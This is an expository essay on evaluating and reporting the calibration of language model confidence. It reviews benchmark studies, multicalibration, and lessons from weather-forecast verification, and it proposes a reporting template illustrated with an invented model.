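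OpenAI's plot also includes all four options for each question, not just the one the model chose, which can make the errors look smaller. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 90%, splits the remaining 10% equally among the other three, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen option is 10 points too high. The other options each get 3.3% but are right 6.7% of the time on average, so their probabilities are 3.3 points too low. The average error over all four options is 5 points, half the error in the answers that users see. The average probability also always matches the share of options that are correct (here 25%), however overconfident the model is, as it does with the cool, near-normal and warm categories in seasonal forecasts. Kadavath and colleagues drew their curves in the same way, but they used only the top option for ECE and noted that this gives a larger error.

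*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measures calibration only on the answer the model chose, using practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The study limits its comparison to "this type of data" and explains that the method works only for multiple choice, but it also suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

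### Questions chosen to be hard

The third early claim comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They measured confidence first by asking OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage, and then by asking each question 100 times and taking the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The stated percentages were consistently too high. By the second measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same questions.

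A ChatGPT model graded the answers, and the researchers disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, so even a model that knew every answer would lose a few marks.

The selection of questions is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to generalize. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This is close to choosing cases by outcome, which would make even a calibrated model look overconfident. The filter still makes GPT-4o look more overconfident, but less than if the writers had picked only its mistakes, because the answers came from several models and only one had to be wrong. The paper gives no estimate of the size of this effect.

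Wei and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude models, which weren't used to filter the questions, also scored low, so the questions are probably hard for most models. This helps with comparisons of accuracy, but it doesn't show how overconfident any of these models would be on unfiltered questions. Wei and colleagues still conclude, without qualification, that models "consistently overstate their confidence".

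The researchers also labeled the questions by topic, including 858 on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art, but they published calibration only for the whole set. Calibration curves for each topic would have been imprecise, because with the 15 confidence bins they used, even the largest topic would average only 57 questions per bin.

Other researchers have since used the same kind of prompt on other questions. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), every model tested was overconfident when it stated confidence above 50%, and larger Qwen2.5 models were better calibrated than smaller ones. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found overconfidence in all the models it tested on software development questions. The overconfidence on SimpleQA is therefore unlikely to be limited to English or general trivia, though all three sets consist of factual questions with short answers.

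*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also adapts the SimpleQA prompt and reports that models from different families consistently attach high confidence to wrong answers. This finding alone doesn't show miscalibration, because even a calibrated model gets about one in ten of its 90% answers wrong. To check whether 90% is too high, a verifier also needs to count the correct answers that received 90%.

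### A headline figure and its mix

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) describe their questions much more fully. They registered their plan in advance, named the 11 models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, and gave the number of questions in each of six English sets before and after cleaning. The models stated their confidence as numbers. The main result is that the models were overconfident by 9 points, claiming 88% confidence on average but answering correctly 79% of the time.

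It is hard to tell which mix of questions that 79% covers, but it may leave out LifeEval, one of the six sets. Accuracy was about 53% on LifeEval, a new set described below, and 59% on logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. It was about 52% on HaluEval, where models judged supplied answers, about half of them deliberately false. Even with perfect scores on the other three sets, an equally weighted average of all six would be only 77%. If each question counts equally instead, the other three sets would need to average about 98% to reach 79%. Without LifeEval, they would need about 93%, which is more plausible.

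The 9-point figure also hides errors in opposite directions. Models were overconfident on the LSAT problems and HaluEval. On SciQ (school-level science questions) and reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, all but the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident. Lowering these models' confidence on science questions by 9 points, based on the headline figure, would make their calibration worse.

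Data cleaning also changed the mix of questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that all the models had answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe". If models fail to give usable answers more often on hard problems, the remaining 86 questions are easier than the original 230.

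For ConfidenceBench, a 2026 test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types, three times each. They found severe overconfidence in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence because, they argued, leaving refusals out would make models that refuse mostly difficult questions look better. They published results for each question type and warned that their findings may not apply to other subjects, languages, long answers or conversations.

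If a model's true accuracy on one type of question is 70%, its observed accuracy on 50 such questions has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Asking each question three times doesn't reduce that variation. A 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy on one type is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

ConfidenceBench also names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score, 0.103. But the Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration. GPT-5 at its standard setting had a marginally lower ECE than Opus, 0.067 against 0.069, a difference well within the variation between runs. The comparison with people is similarly weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105.

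### Difficulty

Michael and colleagues think their results show the hard-easy effect that psychologists have long observed in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Part of this effect can arise mechanically, because if confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will fall too little when questions get harder. Labeling a question set "hard" because models did badly on it is also close to grouping questions by outcome.

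Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex, an age they have already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that its guess is within that margin. LifeEval calculates the true chance from US Social Security life tables, so individual outcomes add no noise. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

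The table covers five of the 11 models. The last column gives a coefficient for how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. It is close to zero if confidence falls as much as the true chance of a correct answer, and close to 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true chance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
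| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

OpenAI's o3 looks nearly perfect on average, with an error of 0.1 points, but its coefficient implies that its overconfidence rises by about 15 points as the best possible guess's chance of success falls from 90% to 10%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with question difficulty.

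Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks. The two findings may be compatible. Kadavath and colleagues used ECE, which ignores direction, so an easy task with confidence 10 points too low and a hard one with confidence 10 points too high would have the same ECE. They also used different models, which were only pretrained, and measured confidence from token probabilities rather than stated percentages.

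LifeEval is an odd task, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, and some models may have seen the life tables in training. Still, it is the cleanest evidence here that calibration depends on difficulty, because little else about the questions changes.

### Language and task

Evidence of differences between languages is more extensive. *Beyond the Final Layer* covers eight model families and more than 100 languages. LLaMA-3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. The gap also appeared with open-ended questions and when models reasoned step by step, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain it.

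Training in one language can affect calibration in another. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) uses two benchmarks, covering 29 and 42 languages. Training models to follow instructions using examples in widely used languages could sharply raise their confidence in languages with little data, while accuracy improved slightly or not at all. A developer who checked only the languages in the training examples would miss this. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, kept models better calibrated in all the languages.

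*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines wording instead of percentages. When GPT-4o used strongly confident language, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The study calls these overconfidence rates, but whether they show overconfidence depends on what readers take the wording to mean. If readers take it to mean "about 89% sure", the English answers are calibrated. The difference between languages is more informative, as long as the phrases convey the same certainty in both.

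These differences matter for systems that use a small model's confidence to decide whether to send a question to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which is about such systems, cites earlier findings that calibration is worse in languages with little data and in those least like English, and questions whether confidence can serve as a universal signal. With a single confidence threshold for all languages, a small model that is overconfident in Swahili would answer too many Swahili questions that should go to the larger model.

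Calibration also varies by task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (2026) scores how well a model's confidence supports the choice between answering and abstaining. Reliability by this measure varied substantially across tasks, and even leading models tended to be overconfident on complex, open-ended ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers the use of models to label texts for research. It has separate reliability diagrams for nine datasets, including politeness, hate speech and argument quality, so a researcher who wants to label hate speech can check the results for that dataset instead of relying on an average.

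Researchers also study shifts in the mix of questions as a problem in its own right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, mentions work on recalibrating models when the proportions of subjects in a sample of MMLU questions change.

### Multicalibration

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can get a pooled ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. A pooled check can therefore miss large errors within groups.

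Correcting each group separately works only when the groups don't overlap. Suppose a model is right on 75% of medical questions and 60% of Spanish ones. A medical question in Spanish belongs to both groups, and neither figure is clearly right for it.

Multicalibration deals with this by requiring calibration in every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea for predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan or have cancer. Such predictions might be calibrated for the whole population but not for a minority within it, and multicalibration was meant to protect against that kind of discrimination.

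*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate error for each group. This error is essentially the reliability term of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. A model is approximately multicalibrated if the error is small in every group on the list.

The basic correction method repeatedly looks for a group and a stated probability where the observed frequency is too far from that probability, then changes the probability for those cases to match the frequency. In the invented example below, each row has 100 questions. The groups are English, Spanish, medicine and history, and the model starts with 70% confidence in every answer.

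| Questions | Accuracy | Original confidence | After correcting by language | After correcting by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, medicine | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| English, history | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Spanish, medicine | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Spanish, history | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The model is right on 80% of English questions and 60% of Spanish ones, so the first correction sets its confidence to those figures. This makes its confidence less accurate on English history questions, where it was already right. But among answers that now have 80% confidence, the medical ones are right 90% of the time and the history ones 70%. The method then corrects both, after which confidence matches accuracy in all four groups.

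The average squared gap falls from 0.015 to 0.005 and then to zero, and the Brier score falls by the same amounts. Every correction of this kind lowers the Brier score, which can't go below zero. The process must therefore stop after a limited number of corrections if the method ignores gaps and groups below set minimum sizes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

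That result applies only to large groups, so it excludes small ones such as questions in a rare language. It also doesn't guarantee calibration for combinations of groups unless those combinations are on the list. Suppose the accuracies in the table were 90%, 50%, 50% and 90% from top to bottom. The model would be right 70% of the time in English, in Spanish, in medicine and in history. Its original 70% confidence would therefore be multicalibrated for those four groups, even though it was off by 20 points in every row. Adding the four combinations to the list would reveal the errors, but each combination has only half as many questions as the groups it comes from.

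If every question were its own group, multicalibration would require the model's confidence in each answer to equal the true chance that the answer is right. No finite test could check that without asking each question many times.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies multicalibration to language models because they perform such different tasks. A model may correctly name the capitals of US states but invent citations for theorems in functional analysis, and a calibration check on pooled answers averages over both. The groups are sets of prompts and answers, and one example can belong to several groups.

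### QA-calibration

Manggala and colleagues, whose corrections for Mistral appeared earlier, also argue that average calibration makes sense for a model built and tested for one task but is questionable for a model that answers all kinds of questions. Their condition, QA-calibration, requires stated confidence to match accuracy within each group of question-and-answer pairs.

The correction is simpler than the one for multicalibration because each question-answer pair belongs to only one group. The analyst sorts past pairs into groups of similar text, divides each group into bins by the model's stated confidence, and calculates the accuracy in each bin. For a new answer, the analyst replaces the stated confidence with the accuracy of its group and bin. A variant called scaling-binning fits a smooth curve to the confidence values and then bins the results, which makes better use of small samples.

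Groups can be chosen using the answer as well as the question. This isn't grouping by outcome, because the answer exists before anyone grades it and can therefore legitimately inform the confidence. For example, if a model tends to be wrong when it answers a date question with a round number, only groups that take the answer into account can reveal this.

Single groups may not match the groups a user cares about. A set of similar texts might contain both English and Spanish questions about medicine, and a correction fitted to the whole set could be wrong for a doctor who asks only in Spanish.

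## Writing a calibration claim that names its population

A calibration claim should let readers tell whether it covers their own questions. Some developers publish no calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

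Weather services describe the cases behind a result in its caption. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology checks its forecasts. The caption of the paper's rain diagram gives the area (inland Australia), the lead time (one day), the period (December 2021 to February 2022) and the readings left out.

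A developer could describe a language model's calibration in the same way. The right-hand column of this table comes from meteorological sources, which don't cover language models, so the left-hand column is inferred from them.

| Step for a language model | Weather precedent |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the model version and the way it gives its confidence | IRI names the five models behind its diagrams |
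| 2. Define the event and the grader | The US rain forecasts count at least 0.01 inch at a specific point |
| 3. Describe how and when the questions were drawn | Bickel and Kim give their cities, their dates and the time of day they collected forecasts |
| 4. Fix the groups before looking at the results | Wilks formed his regions without looking at the observations |
| 5. Give the number of cases, the base rate and the curve for each group | WMO requires diagrams for each latitude band and season |
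| 6. Give the pooled curve with its mix | IRI specifies which months and grid points it pools |
| 7. List what the test left out | Captions give the area and period, and readers work out the rest |
| 8. Say what would end the claim's validity | Wilks warns that a correction works only if future forecasts resemble past ones |

### The model and its confidence

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and one version can behave differently with web search on or with a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). The claim therefore needs the exact version, the settings and the date of the test.

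How a model's confidence is measured can matter as much as which model it is. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compares methods on the small model Llama 3.2-3B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372. The probability it gave to its answer being "true" had an ECE of 0.089, although the model's accuracy was almost the same. On ARC, a set of school science questions, stated confidence did slightly better, at 0.095 against 0.117. If a developer published the lower figure for each set without naming the method, the model would look well calibrated on both sets, although neither method was well calibrated on both.

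Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to state which kind of confidence they tested, because users see only the model's text and not its internal probabilities. Even two kinds of stated confidence can differ. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that training models to give better confidence for single questions did not help them pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training them to make that comparison did not improve their confidence for single questions.

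### The event and the grader

For many years, the Australian Bureau's wind speed forecasts had no exact definition. The automated system forecast a middle value for the sustained wind at each time, while human forecasters aimed closer to the peak within the hour, which was more useful for warnings. Loveday and colleagues report that the Bureau discovered the difference by comparing the forecasts, then defined a separate forecast for each. Before that, a check could have found either set biased, depending on which wind speed it used as the observation.

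A loose definition of "correct" causes the same trouble for language models. One grader might accept an answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose, and another might reject it. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* deliberately leaves the definition of a hallucination open and takes its labels from whoever supplies the data. That suits a method meant to work with any definition, but a calibration claim about a particular model needs a single one.

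The definition also needs a date, because grading standards change. *VERDI* (2026) reports that when a language model grader applied stricter criteria than the existing human labels did, its agreement with those labels fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on one item and from 100% to 91.4% on another. The paper's method flagged 67 cases in which a later review confirmed that the label was out of date. A model tested against the old labels could therefore look better or worse calibrated than it would against current ones.

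Graders should also not see the model's confidence, because it might influence their grades. This precaution has little use in meteorology, where the forecast doesn't affect a rain gauge's reading.

### The questions

Ideally, the developer draws questions at random from those that users ask, and reports their source, their dates and any filters applied. Reporting the filters matters because they can favor questions that a model gets wrong, as in SimpleQA.

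Some exclusions are reasonable. The Australian Bureau leaves weather stations out of a group if they don't represent the surrounding area, such as those on the edge of an exposed cliff. For the rain diagram, Loveday and colleagues left out every case with exactly 0.2 mm of recorded rain, because dew can produce that reading. A developer could likewise drop ambiguous questions, as long as someone identifies them before seeing the model's answers and the claim states how many were dropped.

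A developer may ask each question several times, so the number of answers can exceed the number of questions. Answers to the same question tend to share mistakes. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the question as the unit of sampling and gives each question equal weight. It also corrects confidence on one set of questions and checks it on another, with the same definition of a correct answer throughout.

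### The groups

Groups should be ones a user can recognize before asking, such as the subject or language of a question. Known model weaknesses can suggest other groups. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models' confidence about people's birth dates. One method used on Mistral-7B gave seemingly acceptable results overall, but poor results for rarely mentioned people and people with Asian nationalities. The developer of a biography service could use this finding to choose groups in advance.

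Australian forecasters similarly supplied a group, extreme heat. They believed they improved on automated forecasts in those conditions, but most statistics over all days did not show it. The Bureau then used a score that counts only performance above a high local temperature threshold, without selecting days by their observed temperatures. Loveday and colleagues found that the forecasters had improved on the automated forecasts of extreme heat for the summer of 2019–20. The test measured accuracy, not calibration, but the forecasters held their belief before it was run.

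The developer should also decide how many answers each group needs. Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time. A group needs about 260 of these answers for a 90% chance that the observed frequency falls outside the 99% band. A group with fewer answers can still appear in the results, but a point inside its band would be weak evidence of calibration.

### The results and their limits

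For each group, readers need the number of answers at each stated confidence, the share of those answers that were right, and the group's overall accuracy, which is the base rate. An average of group scores can hide differences between groups as much as a pooled curve does. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) covers predictions in three areas of biology. One classifier, corrected separately in each area, had Brier scores from 0.144 to 0.203, but its average score did not show that range.

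The list of what the test left out matters because there is little reason to assume that calibration extends to new kinds of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers a theory of why pretrained models are calibrated, but strictly, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Its extension to two question sets suggests that a model is likely to be calibrated on both if it can easily distinguish questions in one set from those in the other.

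The last item is when the claim expires. It should expire when the model version, prompt or grading rule changes, or if the test questions are found to have been in the training data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) shows how poorly calibration results can transfer. A correction fitted to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections fitted to the harder set generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. Applying one model's correction to another model could also make calibration on GSM8K much worse.

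### A constructed case

Suppose the developer of a study website covering law, school science and medicine tests an invented model, Model M, on 1,000 questions. Model M states 80% confidence in every answer, which keeps the arithmetic short. Each group therefore has one point on its calibration curve, and its share of right answers is also its base rate.

| Group | Answers | Right | Share right | 99% band for a calibrated model |
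|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 300 | 210 | 70% | 74.1% to 85.9% |
| School science | 500 | 450 | 90% | 75.4% to 84.6% |
| Medicine | 200 | 140 | 70% | 72.7% to 87.3% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 76.7% to 83.3% |

The pooled result is perfect, but every group lies outside its band. For law, the band is 0.8 ± 2.576 × √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or 80% plus or minus 5.9 points, and the error is 10 points. Bröcker's joint test gives a sum of 62.5 for the three groups, and a calibrated model would reach a sum that large less than once in a trillion tests.

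The developer could write:

*Model M is well calibrated. When it is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time.*

This is true of the 1,000 answers taken together, but a reader with a medical question would take it to mean that an 80% answer is wrong one time in five, when the right figure is closer to three in ten. A fuller claim would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | We tested Model M, version 2, in May 2026, with default settings and no web search. |
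| Confidence | The model wrote a percentage after each answer, in response to a fixed prompt (attached). |
| Event and grader | An answer is right if it agrees with our reference answer. Two teachers graded each answer without seeing the confidence, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Questions | We drew 1,000 questions at random from those that users asked on one English-language study website in April 2026. The model answered each question once. |
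| Groups | Law, school science and medicine. We fixed these groups, and the rule for sorting questions, before grading. |
| Group results | At 80% confidence, the model was right on 210 of 300 law questions (70%), 450 of 500 science questions (90%) and 140 of 200 medical questions (70%). All three results are outside the 99% band. |
| Pooled result | The model was right on 800 of 1,000 questions (80%), with a mix of 30% law, 50% science and 20% medicine. |
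| Not tested | Other subjects, languages and websites, long answers, follow-up questions, and confidence other than 80%. |
| Validity | The claim ends if we change the model, prompt or grading rule, or find the test questions in the training data. The pooled result also ends if the mix changes. |

Other developers could use the left-hand column as a template. When space is short, one sentence can give the main result: "When Model M version 2 stated 80% confidence on English questions from one study website in April 2026, it was right 90% of the time in school science but 70% of the time in law and medicine."

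Readers can use the group results to work out the pooled accuracy for their own mix of questions. Law and medicine have the same accuracy here, so the pooled accuracy is 70% plus 20 points times the share of science questions. The expected accuracy would be 70% for a law firm and 88% for a website with 90% science questions. This works only if readers' questions resemble the tested ones within each subject. For example, law students' questions may be easier than a law firm's.

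The group results also show how to improve the confidence values. Replacing 80% with 70% for law and medicine and with 90% for science would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

The bands assume 1,000 separate questions. If the developer had asked 200 questions five times each, and the model had got each one either right every time or wrong every time, the law group would contain only 60 independent cases. Its band would run from 67% to 93%, which includes the observed 70%. The other two groups would also fall inside their bands, so the same percentages would no longer show that the model was miscalibrated in any one subject.

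### The demand for one number

Mason and Weigel (2009) write in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes* that few weather forecasters have escaped being asked how often their forecasts are correct. They accept that any single score loses information, but propose one for officials and the public. It measures how often the forecasts correctly distinguish between two cases with different outcomes, such as a wet day and a dry one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

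For probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, this score equals the area under the ROC curve, so it measures discrimination and can't support a calibration claim. Model M would score 50%, since it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. If it used the corrected figure for each subject, it would score about 66%.

### Where the weather comparison weakens

Researchers have connected the two fields before, but for other purposes. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) uses "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" to explain why probabilities need groups of similar events, and recommends multicalibration to handle the ambiguity. Dey and colleagues compare their corrections for language models with isotonic regression, citing Dimitriadis and colleagues, who used it on rain forecasts for Niger. Borrowing weather services' reporting habits, rather than an example or a method,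 is harder because of four differences between the fields.

A weather service issues forecasts for set places and periods, whether or not anyone reads them, so a verifier can count the forecasts and see which are missing. Language model users choose what to ask, and nobody has a list of all possible questions. A random sample of one website's records from one month can represent the questions asked there that month, but not "all questions", because there are no agreed proportions for the different kinds of questions in that population.

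Users' reactions to a model can also change which questions it gets, whereas reading a weather forecast doesn't change how often it rains. If students notice that Model M is good at science, they may send it more science questions. If the share of science questions rises from 50% to 70%, the pooled figure rises from 80% to 84%, even though the model hasn't changed.

**Grading.** Weather observations also need judgment, as the dew readings show. In southwestern Western Australia, the Bureau's automated wind speed forecasts were too low because some outside weather stations had instruments at non-standard heights, which distorted the data used to correct the forecasts. A meteorologist can measure an instrument's height, but two experts may never agree on whether a long answer about a contract is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider correctness for open-ended answers an unsolved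 problem, and they limit their immediate proposals to tasks with an established way to mark answers.

Even random grading errors can look like miscalibration. Suppose the graders mark 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. Model M's science score would then fall from 90% to 86%, its law and medicine scores from 70% to 68%, and its pooled score from 80% to 77%. The model would appear slightly overconfident overall because most of its answers are right, so graders would mark more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Publishing how often independent graders disagree would give readers some idea of this error.

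**Questions seen in training.** Weather forecasts are checked against weather that hadn't happened when they were made, but a language model may have seen a test question and its answer in training. Suppose Model M had seen 100 of the 300 law questions in training and got all of them right. It would then have answered only 110 of the other 200 correctly, or 55%. Its 80% confidence would be 25 points too high on new law questions, rather than the 10 points measured across all 300.

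*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) avoids this problem by using only prediction market questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training. This is the language model test closest to weather forecast verification. But it measures calibration on predictions about events, so a good result wouldn't show that the model is calibrated on law or medicine. For those subjects, a developer could commission new questions and keep them private.

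Calibration is in one respect easier to check for language models than for weather forecasts. A developer can put the same 1,000 questions to a new version on the day it is ready, whereas weather services often need years of hindcasts to check a revised model. But if developers see each version's results and adjust the model, the test gradually becomes part of its development. Using a fresh sample of questions for each major version would reduce this problem but would require more grading.

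Naming the population is more important for language models than for weather forecasts, because there is no natural list of questions and a reader can't assume any particular mix. The lack of a list also limits what a developer can claim, since it is possible to check "calibrated on questions from this website in April" but not "calibrated on whatever users ask".

### Dividing groups without end

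One objection is that some group will always be miscalibrated. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, makes this point about risk scores for people. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor someone can collect the cases it got wrong and call them a group.

The group in Hu's example could not be used in a fair calibration check, because its membership isn't known before the outcome. But answers can still be divided into miscalibrated groups without breaking that rule. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right on 80% of them. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. The pooled ECE is zero, yet anyone who could recognize the affected questions would know that those answers were wrong.

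In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Qwen3-8B's computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated after a correction for each topic, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it did not. These figures imply that about two fifths of the answers were in the less accurate group.

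Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such regions without choosing groups in advance. They trained a program to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbors. They tested 12 pretrained models on four data sets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. For one set of human preferences between responses, the existing labels "helpful" and "harmless" did not reveal these regions.

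A short list of groups will miss real errors, as the objection says. Those errors would refute a claim that a model is calibrated for every kind of question, but a conditional calibration claim covers only the groups on its list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* offers a useful way to choose them. It calls a group "externally important" if calibration within it is a requirement in its own right, as it might be for a topic such as medicine. Other groups, such as answers whose reasoning weighs several options, mainly help make the confidence more accurate. The developer would use this distinction to promise calibration only for the topics. In the paper, adding reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question sets, while calibration within topics stayed about the same.

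Sample size also limits how many groups the cases can be divided into. If each group needs 260 answers, 1,000 answers are enough for three groups. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) describes a test by Feng and colleagues that checks all the subgroups in a data set for miscalibration at once. It needs fewer cases than methods that typically require tens or hundreds of thousands. A developer could run a test like this after the planned checks, then test any group that appears miscalibrated on new questions before adding it to the claim.

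### Picking flattering groups

Another objection is that developers will choose groups that make their models look good. Model M's developer could combine law and science into one group called "academic subjects". The model was right on 660 of those 800 questions, or 82.5%, which is inside the 99% band of 76.4% to 83.6%. The developer could then drop medicine because it has fewer than 260 answers, and report good calibration in every remaining group.

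Choosing the groups before seeing the results prevents this, as long as the developer also publishes them then. Michael and colleagues registered their plan for testing language models in advance, so the practice is feasible. Dey and colleagues' method for deciding whether to adopt a correction has a similar condition. Its guarantee doesn't cover a procedure chosen after seeing how several performed.

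But registration can't stop a developer from choosing uninformative groups at the outset. If the developer splits the questions into those sent before noon and those sent after, and both halves have the same mix of subjects, Model M will look perfectly calibrated in both. A better safeguard may be to have someone other than the developer choose the groups. In weather forecasting, WMO, rather than the forecasting centers, prescribes the latitude bands and seasons for long-range forecasts. A hospital that buys a language model could choose the groups that matter to its staff, and an industry body could set a minimum list.

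Developers could also publish one line for each answer, with the question's subject and language, the stated confidence and the grade. Others could then check groups that the developer had ignored, without seeing the questions. Users' privacy would sometimes limit the detail in these lines. The developer would still choose the test questions, so an outside evaluator should draw the sample when much depends on the result.

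### The chance that a single answer is right

The third objection is that users want to know about a single answer, and they can't learn that from group results. For example, if Model M answers a question about forensic chemistry with 80% confidence, the answer could be grouped with its 80% answers in law, which are right 70% of the time, or with those in science, which are right 90% of the time.

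An individual belongs to many groups, and scores that are calibrated in one may be miscalibrated in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that it is a fallacy to take calibration within a chosen group to settle what an individual's score means. Adding "on average" to a calibration claim doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't specify which group the average covers.

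*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the reference class problem is not a problem. In this account, it is most serious for theories that give each event one true probability. If probabilities are instead predictions that people construct with models, the 70% and the 90% can both be sound because they use different information about the question, though the user still has to decide which one to act on.

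The idea of one true probability is especially hard to apply to a language model's answer. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* points out that once the question and answer are fixed, the grade may be fixed too. The probability that the answer is correct would then be either 0 or 1, even though nobody knows which.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains how group results can show that a model is wrong. We can't measure one person's chance of dying within a year, but with enough data we can measure the death rate in a large group. If a model's average prediction for that group doesn't match the rate, the model is wrong. Similarly, 140 right answers out of 200 are good evidence that Model M's 80% is too high for medical questions in general, though they can't show which 60 answers to distrust.

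That is enough for many decisions. A clinic that receives 1,000 such answers should expect about 300 to be wrong instead of 200, and can plan its checking accordingly. This information is less useful to someone with a single question about forensic chemistry. The best guide would be a graded sample of forensic chemistry questions. Without one, the gap between 70% and 90% is a good reason to check the answer.
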